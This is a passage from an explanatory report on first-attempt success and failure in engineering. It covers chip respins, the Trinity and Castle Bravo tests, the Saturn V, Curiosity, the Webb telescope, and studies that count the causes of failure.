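Participants report on their own projects, and someone who joined late or worked on only one block may not know every reason for a respin. Siemens, which publishes the results, also has a commercial interest in them. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens manager who cited the drop while presenting the company's AI verification tools. However, Siemens says it left its sales teams' customer list out of the sample to limit bias, and for years it published a stable success rate, although a falling one would have been better for sales.

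A respin is a much milder failure than a lost rocket. Nearly everything on the first chips may work, and engineers can study them on a bench for as long as they like. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to an executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. These companies use first silicon as a test, much as SpaceX used its early Starships, so counting respins overstates how often engineers were surprised.

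### What forces a respin

Survey participants can name more than one kind of fault. Logic and functional errors, in which the circuit does the wrong thing, have remained the most common. In 2022, the next four most common were faults in analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips in a batch that work), according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. By 2024, logic errors were stable or declining, while faults in yield, reliability, safety and security features were increasing, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

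Most of the logic errors are design mistakes. Others arise because the specification changed during the project, or was wrong or incomplete from the start. If the specification is wrong, a faulty design may still pass simulation, because engineers check the results against that specification.

Physical effects also cause some respins. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, contributed to 41 percent of respins in 2020. Their behaviour depends on small differences between transistors, so a simulation is only as accurate as its model of what the factory will produce. An earlier edition of the survey also found that first-silicon success had fallen, even though logic and clocking faults had become less common since 2012. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* attributes that fall to signals that arrived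 too early or too late, voltage drops across the chip, and faults where analog and digital circuits meet.

Even digital circuits can have a fault that an ordinary logic simulation doesn't show. Most chips have several clocks that are not synchronized. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, a software vendor's article about the 2024 survey, reports that 95 percent of designs have at least two such clock areas. If a signal passes from one area to another at the wrong instant, it can hover briefly between 0 and 1. Engineers know about all these effects and have tools to check for them. The effects are modelled, unlike flutter at Tacoma Narrows, but the models are approximate and a team can apply them badly.

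FPGAs help separate design mistakes from manufacturing trouble, because the factory has already made and tested the chip before the designer starts. In 2024, 87 percent of FPGA projects released a product with at least one serious bug, and 60 percent released one with two or more, according to Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. An FPGA team can usually correct a bug by loading a new design, so it has less reason to look for every bug before release, and these figures are not a fair estimate of how often a careful team would err. They do show that engineers make many serious mistakes even when no new physics is involved.

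### Why better tools have not raised the rate

A chip's first silicon can have a low chance of success even when the team checks the design carefully. Suppose a chip has 1,000 features, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that forces a respin. The chance that the first silicon needs no respin is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the next chip has 3,000 features and the team checks each one just as well, the chance falls to 5 percent. Real faults are not independent or equally likely, so these figures are only illustrative.

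Chips have become much more complicated, and companies have put far more effort into checking them. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reports that the average project had 4.8 verification engineers at its busiest in 2007 and 11.4 in 2020, while the number of design engineers rose only from 7.8 to 10.3. Verification took up 56 percent of project time in 2020. This extra work kept the rate of first-silicon success roughly constant. Companies used better tools to build more ambitious chips, so even a superhuman designer might not raise the rate if customers kept asking for harder ones.

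Chips have become more complex partly because they are larger and partly because more of them contain processors. The share with at least one processor rose from 68 percent in 2020 to 84 percent in 2024, and in 2026 nearly all chips had one. A processor runs software, so the team has to check how the circuits behave with programs that may not exist yet. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist behind the survey, thinks the addition of processors matters more than the growth in size, but he cautions that the survey cannot identify a single cause of the recent fall.

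In the 2014 and 2016 surveys, small chips did worse than large ones, which suggests that the number of possible states is not the main obstacle. One reason may be that large chips get more attention. In 2020, chips with more than 80 million gates averaged 17.6 verification engineers at the busiest point, compared with 4.7 for chips with fewer than a million. Small chips also often contain sensors and other analog parts. In 2022, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates needed a respin because of analog faults.

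Good verification seems to help. In 2016, projects that used more of the advanced verification methods were more likely to succeed with first silicon, and Clarke reports that users of formal verification had fewer respins in 2024. These correlations may not be causal, because a company that can afford formal verification may also have better engineers and more time. Following a safety standard did not noticeably improve first-silicon success in 2016, perhaps because safety features are complicated and add faults.

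Novelty alone cannot explain the failures. Many chips are derivatives, which modify an earlier product or reuse large parts of it, and the overall success rate includes both these and completely new designs. If only 5 percent of projects succeeded in 2026, then either almost none were derivatives or many derivatives needed respins too. At the leading edge, many chips are one-offs that large technology companies design for their own use. But reuse has its own risks, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed, and flaws in reused blocks are one of the survey's categories of error.

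Inexperience and haste probably contribute to these failures. Foster says the decline is especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. He gives no separate rates for them, and his article promotes a Siemens product, but his claim is consistent with the record for rockets, where new companies failed more often than experienced ones. Three-quarters of chip projects were behind schedule in 2024. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said that within two or three weeks of joining a project, his team regularly finds error cases the designers missed because they had run out of time.

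### The effect of AI tools so far

AI has spread quickly through verification work. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of all survey participants used it beyond trial projects in 2026, though only 9 percent had integrated it broadly. The survey defined AI loosely, to include older machine-learning and optimization methods. Participants used it mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests, and measure how much of the design their tests had covered. They most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. Siemens (2026) likewise promotes its latest AI toolkit largely on speed.

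Faster debugging does not necessarily reduce respins. The survey's headline results contain no evidence that AI has raised first-silicon success, which fell from 14 to 5 percent in the two years before the 2026 edition. They don't show that AI made it worse either, because the chips and people in the sample may also have changed. Comparing AI users with non-users would not help much yet, because the sample probably has too few non-users. If AI use was equally common among the 320 people working on chips other than FPGAs, about 55 of them were non-users, and at a 5 percent success rate only about three of those would have had good first silicon. Many of the chips in the 2026 survey were also probably well under way before the newest tools appeared.

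## Large first attempts that worked

The engineers who launched the James Webb Space Telescope had one chance to unfold it, without the option of making a corrected version as a chip company can, and it worked. The first nuclear explosion, the first flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket and the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars also succeeded. None of these projects went entirely as predicted, and the Saturn V's second flight went much worse than its first.

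### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project set off the first nuclear explosion on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity in the New Mexico desert. The device used a new method called implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium had to squeeze it evenly from all sides to start a runaway chain reaction.

The team rehearsed what it could before the Trinity test. On 7 May it blew up 108 tons of ordinary TNT, as described in *100 ton event served as dress rehearsal for Trinity Site* (Eckles, 2015). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the bomb, the blast let the team check its timing and calibrate its instruments. Two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz fired a copy of the bomb without plutonium.

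Creutz's results at first suggested that the real bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, then found that his colleagues had miscalculated them. The unit that triggered the explosives also failed its last trial, which the Nuclear Museum attributes to parts worn out by months of practice. Both were false alarms, but a more cautious team might have postponed the bomb because of them.

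No rehearsal could show the yield, the explosion's energy expressed as a weight of TNT. *The greatest unknown was how much energy would be released* (Seyl, 2026) takes its title from this problem. At first the number of splitting nuclei doubles roughly every hundred-millionth of a second, and the reaction ends when the core blows itself apart. A small error in estimating how long the core holds together can therefore cause a large error in the predicted yield. To calculate that time, physicists needed plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature, but they could not measure it under such extreme conditions.

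On 10 July 1945, the Los Alamos scientists still thought the Trinity test would most probably yield only 4,000 tons, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on explosives, bet on about 1,000 tons, as he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties*. The actual yield was 21,000 tons, or about 24,800 in a 2021 reanalysis cited by the encyclopedia article *Trinity (nuclear test)*. The 4,000-ton estimate was too low by a factor of five or six.

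The organizers had planned their safety measures for up to 20,000 tons, five times the most probable yield, and the explosion used up all of this margin. They had no good way to calculate how much margin they needed, so a more confident team might have allowed for less.

The Manhattan Project did not test its other design, which fired one piece of uranium into another. The physicists were confident in this simpler method and had enough uranium for only one bomb, according to *The Trinity Test*, a US government history. Most of the bomb left for the Pacific on 14 July, before Trinity, and it also worked the first time, exploding over Hiroshima on 6 August.

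### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives the predicted yield as 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million, while Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives 6 million as the predicted maximum. The bomb yielded 15 million tons, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog calls the resulting fallout on inhabited islands the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

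The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the fuel, lithium deuteride. This is a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In the main fusion reaction, deuterium joins with tritium, a still heavier form, and releases a fast neutron. The bomb makes its tritium from lithium as it explodes. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and both can supply tritium (³H) and helium (⁴He):

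⁶Li + neutron → ³H + ⁴He

⁷Li + fast neutron → ³H + ⁴He + slower neutron

Lithium-6 reacts with slow neutrons as well as fast ones, and the reaction releases energy. Lithium-7 needs a fast neutron, and its reaction absorbs energy but also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6.

About 40 percent of the lithium in Bravo's fuel was lithium-6. In the usual account, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* repeats, the designers counted on the lithium-6 and treated the lithium-7 as nearly inert. But the lithium-7 supplied extra tritium, and the yield rose to about two and a half times the prediction.

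In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), the Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick say this explanation is false. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated how readily lithium-7 makes tritium when hit by a fusion neutron. The estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one way the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated Bravo with modern programs, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with Livermore's own programs.

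Bates and Chadwick do not say how much lithium-7 contributed, and they cite an internal report for the calculation, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Still, two laboratories with separate programs agree, and Los Alamos had no obvious motive to reject an explanation that appears in its own documents, so the usual account is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

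Bravo proved that the solid fuel worked, as its designers had wanted. Their prediction of its yield was badly wrong, though less so than the one for Trinity. Other predictions in the same series of tests were also wrong. Sonicbomb, a hobbyist site, reports that two devices yielded more than twice as much as expected and that another, Koon, yielded far less than expected.

### The first two flights of the Saturn V

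The Saturn V was 111 metres tall and had three stages, the first two of which had never flown. Wernher von Braun's team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center planned to test the stages one at a time, with dummy upper stages on the first flight. In November 1963, George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered an "all-up" test instead, with every stage live on the first flight and an Apollo spacecraft on top. He thought NASA didn't have the time or money to reach the Moon by 1970 any other way.

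Von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity", according to *Stages to Saturn*, NASA's history of the rocket. One asked how anybody could assign a probability of success to a stage that had never flown. Another wrote years later that neither Mueller nor his opponents could guarantee they were right.

Engineers spent the next four years testing the parts on the ground. The first-stage engines had to run for about 150 seconds in flight, and had already run for an average of 650 seconds each on a test stand. NASA allowed for a working life of 1,400 seconds.

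In March 1967, teams had 1,200 problems to work through on the assembled rocket, including a stray bolt in an engine. In June, inspectors found about 80 flawed welds in another rocket's second stage. This rocket's second stage had similar flaws, so the teams had to take the rocket apart. A countdown rehearsal planned for six days began on 29 September and ended on 14 October, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*.

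Ground tests could not reproduce the whole flight, which required the stages to separate at high speed and the third stage to restart after about three hours of weightlessness. On 9 November 1967, all of this worked. The first stage separated within 1.2 seconds of the predicted time. The third stage restarted even though the pressure in its hydrogen tank was below the expected minimum. Afterwards, von Braun admitted he had not believed such a flawless flight was possible on the first try.

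The second flight, Apollo 6, took off on 4 April 1968, again without a crew. After about two minutes, vibrations in the engines matched a natural frequency of the whole vehicle, and the rocket began to shake lengthwise, an effect called pogo. Later, two of the five second-stage engines shut down. The rocket reached a lopsided orbit, where the third stage failed to restart. Von Braun said astronauts would have returned safely, but could not have gone to the Moon.

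Investigators traced the engine failures to thin fuel lines with flexible, accordion-like sections. In flight, one line broke on a second-stage engine, and the automatic system then sent part of the shutdown command to the wrong engine, which stopped as well. A line on the third-stage engine also failed. In ground tests, the lines were so cold that air around them turned to liquid, collected under their metal covering and damped their vibration. This couldn't happen in space, where there is no air. When engineers tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight broke within 100 seconds.

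If the first rocket had the same fuel lines, as seems likely, its success was partly luck. It also experienced pogo, but at only 0.1 g, compared with up to 0.6 g on Apollo 6. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* attributes the milder shaking to the crude dummy payload on the first flight.

The engineers removed the flexible sections and put helium in the first stage's oxygen system to absorb the pulsations. They tested both changes on the ground in August 1968. The next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December, and a new pogo vibration appeared in its second stage. NASA had not detected this vibration on the first two flights, but those rockets had carried few instruments in the second stage.

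### Curiosity's landing

NASA's Curiosity rover, with a mass of about 900 kilograms, reached Mars in August 2012. NASA's previous rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, had a fifth of that mass and had bounced to a stop inside airbags. Curiosity was too heavy for airbags to protect, and engineers worried that a rover on top of a legged lander might not get down safely.

They used a "sky crane" instead. A heat shield and a parachute slowed the spacecraft, and then a platform with eight rocket engines took over. About 20 metres above the ground, the platform began to lower the rover on three nylon cords while it continued to descend. Once the wheels were on the ground, the engines had less weight to support and needed less thrust. When the computer detected the drop in thrust, it cut the cords and flew the platform away to crash at a safe distance. This method didn't need leg sensors like those that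 probably caused Mars Polar Lander to crash.

Curiosity's landing method was new, but many of its parts were based on older designs. NASA had used the same shape of heat shield and the same type of parachute since Viking, and based the engines on Viking's. Engineers opened full-size parachutes in a large wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. They also practised lowering a rover on its cords and simulated thousands of landings, but they could not rehearse the full descent on Earth.

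The rover landed about 2 kilometres from the centre of its target area, which was 20 kilometres long. There were minor surprises. Pebbles thrown up by the engines probably broke one of the wind sensors, and sharp rocks later punctured the wheels sooner than expected. NASA landed Perseverance in the same way in 2021.

NASA planned to launch Curiosity in 2009, but the motors for its wheels and arm were not ready. NASA waited for the next launch window, in 2011, and the cost rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. The delay gave the landing system's engineers two more years for tests, although their system had not caused it.

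### The unfolding of the Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope had to fold up to fit inside its rocket and unfold on its way to an orbit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. Its main mirror is 6.5 metres wide, and its sunshield has five thin layers, each the size of a tennis court. Webb had 344 single points of failure, items whose failure could end the mission. In Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021), NASA's science chief says this was three times as many as in a Mars landing.

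They included 178 release devices that held the folded parts in place. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, estimate that each type had a 0.9994 to 0.9996 chance of working. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 178 would work was between

0.9994¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.90 and 0.9996¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.93.

That leaves a 7 to 10 percent chance that at least one would stick, not counting other possible failures. The real risk may have been lower because the device estimates were cautious, or higher if many devices shared a fault.

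Engineers unfolded the complete James Webb Space Telescope twice on the ground during nearly two years of testing. They could not connect all the parts of the fine pointing system in a single test, so they checked it with separate tests and simulations (Parrish and Starr, 2022, *Launching and Deploying the James Webb Space Telescope*). As they expected, they adjusted the system's software in space.

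The team also prepared for parts that might stick. They could resend a command, switch to spare electronics or, as a last resort, spin the whole telescope to pull a stuck part free. Webb carried at least ten years' worth of fuel, and an accurate launch on 25 December 2021 left enough for more than 20 years.

Six days later, the team commanded the last release devices on the sunshield to open. Switches should then have confirmed that a protective cover had rolled out of the way, but they did not. After investigating for about two hours, engineers noticed that a temperature sensor had cooled rapidly, which could happen only if the rolled-up cover had put it in shadow. The cover's springs had probably been colder than predicted and rolled it up too forcefully, so it missed the switches.

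The James Webb Space Telescope had fully unfolded by 8 January 2022. One of the engineers told NASASpaceflight that the team was ["basically repeating some of our ground deployment scenarios"](#).

Planners in the late 1990s hoped to launch Webb in 2007 for about $1 billion. It launched in 2021 and cost about $10 billion. Some of the later delays were due to mistakes during assembly and testing. Workers cleaned valves with the wrong solvent, dozens of sunshield screws came loose in a vibration test, and faulty wiring applied too much voltage to some of the equipment. Kalia and colleagues cite an estimate that human errors added $600 million and 18 months to the project.

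An independent board advised NASA to now put success ahead of cost and schedule, and to search for hidden faults in parts already assembled (NASA 2018). NASA agreed and postponed the launch again. In late 2019, a release device failed in a test, and the supplier redesigned it. If the launch date had been fixed, the team might have had to fly the old devices.

Kalia and colleagues credit much of Webb's success to a stricter inspection system, which included about 600 checks at the launch site. They helped design that system, and one successful telescope is not enough to tell which checks mattered. By their own estimate of the release devices, Webb would probably have unfolded successfully even if nobody had found another fault.

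### What the successes have in common

In all four projects, engineers tested the parts separately and allowed some margin. Most of the teams also had plenty of money. But such features are easy to find in projects chosen because they succeeded. They could explain the successes only if they were rarer among comparable projects that failed, and several of the failed projects had them too.

Ariane 5 failed on its first flight even though its guidance units had passed their own tests, and the Kemper gasifier failed even though Southern Company had run a small version for years. Senior experts had reviewed Mars Polar Lander and were satisfied with the software that probably caused its loss. So independent review doesn't guarantee much, though Webb's review board did get more time for inspections.

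Some of the successful teams were not free to delay, either. The leaders of the Trinity test chose 16 July because it was the earliest date every division could be ready. Mueller adopted all-up testing because he was short of time. Only Curiosity and Webb clearly benefited from long postponements.

Margin is the most likely cause of these successes, because in some cases we can say what would have happened without it. The Hanford reactor could not have reached full power without its spare fuel channels. At Trinity, safety measures designed for exactly 4,000 tons would have been far too weak. The Saturn V's long engine tests are less convincing, because they did not reveal the weak fuel lines.

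These successes may not need a special explanation. Experienced developers succeeded on the first flight of 13 of 18 new rockets, so success is the normal result for them. NASA had also landed on Mars several times before Curiosity. A fair comparison would record the testing, margin and time behind ambitious projects that failed as well as those that succeeded.

### First nuclear tests

Countries' first nuclear tests form a small group that nobody has to select by outcome. Eight countries are known to have tested nuclear weapons.

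| Country | First test | Approximate yield (tons of TNT) | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 21,000 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 22,000 | Spies obtained the Trinity design |
| Britain | 1952 | 25,000 | Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1960 | 60,000–70,000 | Little direct help |
| China | 1964 | 22,000 | Early Soviet assistance |
| India | 1974 | 8,000–12,000 | Reactor supplied by Canada |
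| Pakistan | 1998 | About 10,000 (disputed) | Reportedly a Chinese design |
| North Korea | 2006 | Less than 1,000 | Unclear |

All eight first tests produced a nuclear explosion. North Korea's is usually considered a partial failure because it yielded less than the roughly 4,000 tons of TNT the country had reportedly told China to expect. Counting it as a failure gives a failure rate of 1 in 8 (12.5 percent), with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 47 percent. If any nuclear explosion counts as a success, the failure rate is zero, with an interval from 0 to 32 percent. Either way, eight tests are too few to show that first nuclear tests are more reliable than experienced developers' first rockets.

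The eight tests were also not independent, because most of the later countries learned from earlier ones, and all knew that a bomb could work. A government might have hidden a test that produced no explosion. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and South Africa built some, but neither has acknowledged a test, so the table doesn't show whether their first designs would have worked.

Counting by laboratory would give a less favourable picture. Livermore, founded in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, had access to much of what Los Alamos had learned. Its first two test devices, in 1953, each yielded only about 200 tons, well below predictions. Koon, which disappointed in 1954, was Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test.

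## Why the first attempts failed

Two bombs that Livermore tested in 1953 count as failures because their explosions were weak, but they did explode, and the laboratory could test others. A rocket that fell as far short of its intended performance would have lost its satellite. Failure rates from different fields therefore measure different things, and none alone shows why the attempts failed.

### Failure rates by field

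| Reference class | Outcome counted | Rate | Sample | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets by developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | Flight failed | 73% | 11 | Explosions before lift-off |
| New rockets by experienced developers, 1980–2002 | Flight failed | 28% | 18 | Explosions before lift-off |
| Mars missions by agencies with no earlier working spacecraft there, 1960–2020 | Mission failed, including at launch | 61% | 18 | Partial failures |
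| Mars missions by all other agencies, 1960–2020 | Mission failed, including at launch | 34% | 29 | Partial failures and failed instruments |
| Organizations' first Moon landing attempts, 2013–June 2025 | Lander lost | 56% | 9 | Landers that tipped over but worked |
| Bridges with a record span, from 1883 | Collapsed outright | 9% | 11 | Bridges that were new in other ways, such as a slender deck |
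| Large sodium-cooled reactors with a published load factor | Lifetime load factor below 50 percent | 80% | 5 | How much of the loss was political |
| Chemical plants in the 1981 RAND study | Output below 85 percent of design capacity in months 7–12 | 51% | 43 | Abandoned plants and later repairs |
| Chips in the 2026 industry survey | Needed at least one respin | 95% | About 320 | How serious the fault was |
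| Countries' first nuclear tests | Yield far below expectation | 13% | 8 | Secret tests that produced no explosion |

The rates for rockets, Mars missions and Moon landings are roughly comparable, because each counts machines that did not do their job and that nobody could repair. Newcomers failed in 56 to 73 percent of cases, and experienced teams in 28 to 34 percent. With samples this small, the differences between the fields could easily be due to chance. The rates also overlap in what they measure, because many of the Mars failures were rocket failures. Experienced agencies sometimes sent familiar designs to Mars, so their 34 percent failure rate includes missions that were not first attempts.

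The figures for reactors, chemical plants and chips should not be ranked with those for rockets, because they count shortfalls that the owners could often correct. None of the sodium-cooled reactors was a total failure. A reactor can lose months of output because of a leaking pipe, but a similar leak can destroy a rocket.

If serious faults occur independently and a new machine has an average of *m* of them, the chance that it has none is e^(−*m*). A 5 percent success rate for chips therefore implies an average of 3 faults that force a respin, while the 72 percent success rate of experienced rocket developers implies an average of 0.33 faults that ruin the flight. A chip company can make another batch, so it has less reason to keep checking, and it may order a respin for a fault as mild as high power consumption. The ninefold difference therefore doesn't measure how careless the designers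 are.

### Five causes

Sorting failures by cause gives a better idea of how many the engineers could have prevented.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake that existing knowledge could have caught | The team had the information, or could easily have got it, and an ordinary check would have exposed the error | Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter, the weight of the Quebec Bridge, most logic errors in chips |
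| An unmodelled phenomenon | The calculations left out an effect that mattered | Xenon in B Reactor, the sideways push of crowds on the Millennium Bridge |
| Missing data about the environment | The team understood the effect but not the conditions at the site | The InSight heat probe |
| A fault in manufacture or operation | The design was sound, but somebody built or used it wrongly | The last command to Viking 1, the safety switch on the Odysseus Moon lander |
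| A known danger that the organization did not act on | Somebody had identified the danger, and the project went ahead without a remedy | The RBMK control rods |

We can't tell how common each cause is by counting these examples, because they come from well-documented accidents, and an accident is easier to document if investigators can find its cause. Several other cases could go in more than one row.

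### Cases that fit more than one cause

Tacoma Narrows is the best known of these failures. The designers' theory covered only traffic and steady wind, so it did not model flutter. Aircraft engineers had known about flutter since the First World War, and by 1935 they had a mathematical theory of it for thin wings. If what aircraft engineers knew counts, the collapse was due to a mistake that somebody could have caught. The danger was also partly known once the deck began to move, although the bridge's engineers tried to respond by tying the deck down and testing models.

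The aircraft theory would not have been enough by itself, because it described air flowing smoothly around a thin wing, whereas the air separated from the bridge's blunt girders. Knowing the theory would have given a designer good reason to order a wind-tunnel test, but the designer would still have needed the test to find the critical wind speed. Similarly, the Millennium Bridge's designers would have needed tests with crowds even if they had known about earlier swaying bridges.

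Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on whose knowledge we count. The team may have had the information needed to predict it in its own files, as with Mars Climate Orbiter, or another profession may have had part of that information. In other cases nobody had it, but a ground test could have provided it. Only a few failures, such as that of the InSight heat probe, depended on facts the team could not have learned without going to the site.

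Ground tests can also miss a fault because air affects the results. The weak fuel lines on the Saturn V survived their tests because liquid air damped their vibration. Air also hid a fault in Falcon 1, an early SpaceX rocket, before its first flight with a new engine. Go and colleagues explain that leftover fuel produced some thrust after the engine shut down, which pushed the first stage into the second. The stages separated 1.5 seconds after shutdown, a delay that had been long enough for the old engine. Engineers had tested the new one at sea level, which masked the extra thrust. The physics was familiar in both cases, and a test in a vacuum would probably have exposed the problem, but the engineers first had to realize that air was affecting their results.

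The wording of an explanation can also affect how a failure is classified. A Pegasus XL rocket veered off course in 1994 because engineers had designed its autopilot with an incorrect aerodynamic model. "Incorrect" could mean that they miscalculated an effect they knew about or that they left one out.

The Space Shuttle Challenger had flown before its loss in 1986, but never in such cold weather. NASA launched it at about 3°C, although experience from earlier flights suggested a minimum of about 12°C. The cold made the rubber seals in a booster joint less flexible, and hot gas escaped through the joint. *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2019), a NASA study, links the accident to the "normalization of deviance", in which engineers see a part behave unexpectedly, nothing terrible happens, and they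 come to expect that behaviour instead of correcting it. Because rubber is well known to stiffen in the cold, Challenger fits best among the known dangers, although its record of successful flights would have looked reassuring.

### Studies that counted causes

Matousek and Schneider (1976) studied the causes of about 800 structural failures in Europe in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, a report from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Hauser (1979) reviewed the results in English in *Lessons From European Failures* and concluded that very few of the errors were unavoidable, and that a little more checking would have helped considerably in most cases. Love (2011) cites the Swiss report for the claim that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 percent of failures in buildings, bridges and similar structures. A gross error is a plain mistake, not an unlucky combination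 of a heavy load and a weak beam.

Later studies of structures reach similar conclusions. Terwel's *Structural safety* (2014) attributes 80 to 85 percent of structural failures to human and organizational problems in design and construction, though this figure may rest partly on the same evidence as the earlier studies. Frühwald's *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* examined 127 cases. Designers had caused about half and building-site workers about a quarter, while the quality and production of the wood accounted for only about 11 percent. Such surveys probably miss many cases. In *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, Duckenfield complains that the lessons of failures stay hidden and that no engineer wants to admit an error that looks obvious in hindsight.

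People may miss errors that they could have caught with existing knowledge. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected reports of 275 errors from consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. In 211 of them (77 percent), the structure collapsed or showed damage such as cracks or leaks. The true share is probably lower, because an engineer who finds an error on a drawing may correct it and never report it to a survey.

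Most buildings are not first-of-a-kind, so these surveys probably overstate how often existing knowledge could have prevented the failure of a truly new design. Studies of rockets are more relevant, though they also include many flights of established models.

The NASA study covers 54 failures and other serious incidents, involving 26 launch vehicles, 16 spacecraft and 12 other systems such as aircraft and test facilities. Two of the three people who wrote it, Ross and Nieberding, had worked on more than 60 launches. The study sorts the root causes into 12 groups and lists more than one root cause for most cases. Human factors made up 87 percent of the root causes, and hardware failures less than 9 percent. Too little testing, poor systems engineering, engineering errors and mistakes in writing or following procedures together made up 63 percent. The random failure of a part was the sole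 root cause in only one case.

The types of root cause did not change over time, and they were much the same for launch vehicles and spacecraft. Failures on development flights also resembled those on operational flights. If that is right, new rockets fail more often because they contain more of the usual kinds of mistake, not a special kind. But these findings rest on the judgement of two experts, who chose the cases themselves.

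Go and colleagues assigned each of the 52 American launch failures in their data to a single class. They attributed 48 percent to process, 35 percent to design and 6 percent to weather, and could not explain the other 11 percent. Process includes errors in manufacture, assembly, repair and software. Design combines ordinary design errors with flight conditions that the engineers had not understood, such as unexpected vibration or airflow.

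Neither study shows how often software contributes to accidents. Williams and colleagues put software failures in their own group and consider them a minor root cause, but a software fault can also be counted under testing, engineering or communication. Software doesn't wear out, so a failure usually comes from a mistake in specifying, writing or checking it. Ariane 5's guidance software ran as its programmers had written it, but on a flight path they had not considered.

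A 1999 Titan IVB launch illustrates the difficulty. The rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after somebody entered an exponent in the flight software as 0 instead of 1. The people who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and staff at the launch site saw something odd but did not pursue it. Williams and colleagues scored this failure in five of their 12 groups. Nancy Leveson analysed the same accident in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and Williams and colleagues say she needed 30 pages for an initial assessment of the software problem alone. She thinks the distinction between immediate and root causes is artificial and may get in the way of finding the true causes.

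### Why the shares are uncertain

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the definition of a root cause. NASA's rules define it as an organizational factor, which almost guarantees a human cause. Ross and Nieberding identified the actions that would have prevented each failure and treated their absence as its root causes. By that method, even the xenon in B Reactor would have a human cause, because a longer test of a smaller reactor could have revealed it. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the failures anyone could reasonably have foreseen.

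Investigators also tend to stop when they reach a cause they can name and correct. Go and colleagues classified failures by the main correction the inquiry recommended, so the same accident would count as a process failure if the inquiry recommended a new procedure, but as a design failure if it recommended a sturdier design.

Two Taurus XL launches show that the stated cause of a failure can be misleading. On the first rocket, in 2009, the fairing around the satellite did not come off. NASA's investigators found four possible causes but could not determine which was responsible. The manufacturer blamed a faulty part in the system that supplied hot gas to push the fairing away. The second rocket, in 2011, used a cold gas system with an extra pressure sensor, and its fairing did not come off either. The sensor showed that the gas system had worked, so investigators suspected a joint that was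 supposed to break. In 2017, Go and colleagues still listed the two failures as faults in different components. In 2019, NASA announced that the joints on both rockets had contained substandard aluminium and that the supplier had falsified test results.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. After an accident, investigators know which of many warnings mattered, and the decision to ignore it looks foolish. But the engineers had to judge that warning among many others, most of which came to nothing. The Trinity test went ahead despite two false alarms, and it worked. If it had failed, investigators would have called them clear warnings and blamed the leaders for ignoring them.

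Similarly, JPL found that 14 of Mars Polar Lander's 44 functions had been inadequately prepared. If any of these 14 had destroyed the lander, the inquiry could have shown that the team had neglected it. An inquiry into a rushed project can therefore nearly always find a neglected warning. This does not excuse the team, since 14 weak points are far too many.

Finding out why projects fail would require examining successful projects just as closely. Williams and colleagues used 21 failures among 359 launches to build a method for predicting failure, and gave every successful launch a score of zero for human problems. They admit that many of the successes would have scored above zero if anyone had examined them. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether poor communication or inadequate testing was more common in the failures than in the successes. They also acknowledge that hindsight is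 perhaps the method's greatest weakness, because a decision that looks bad afterwards often seemed correct at the time.

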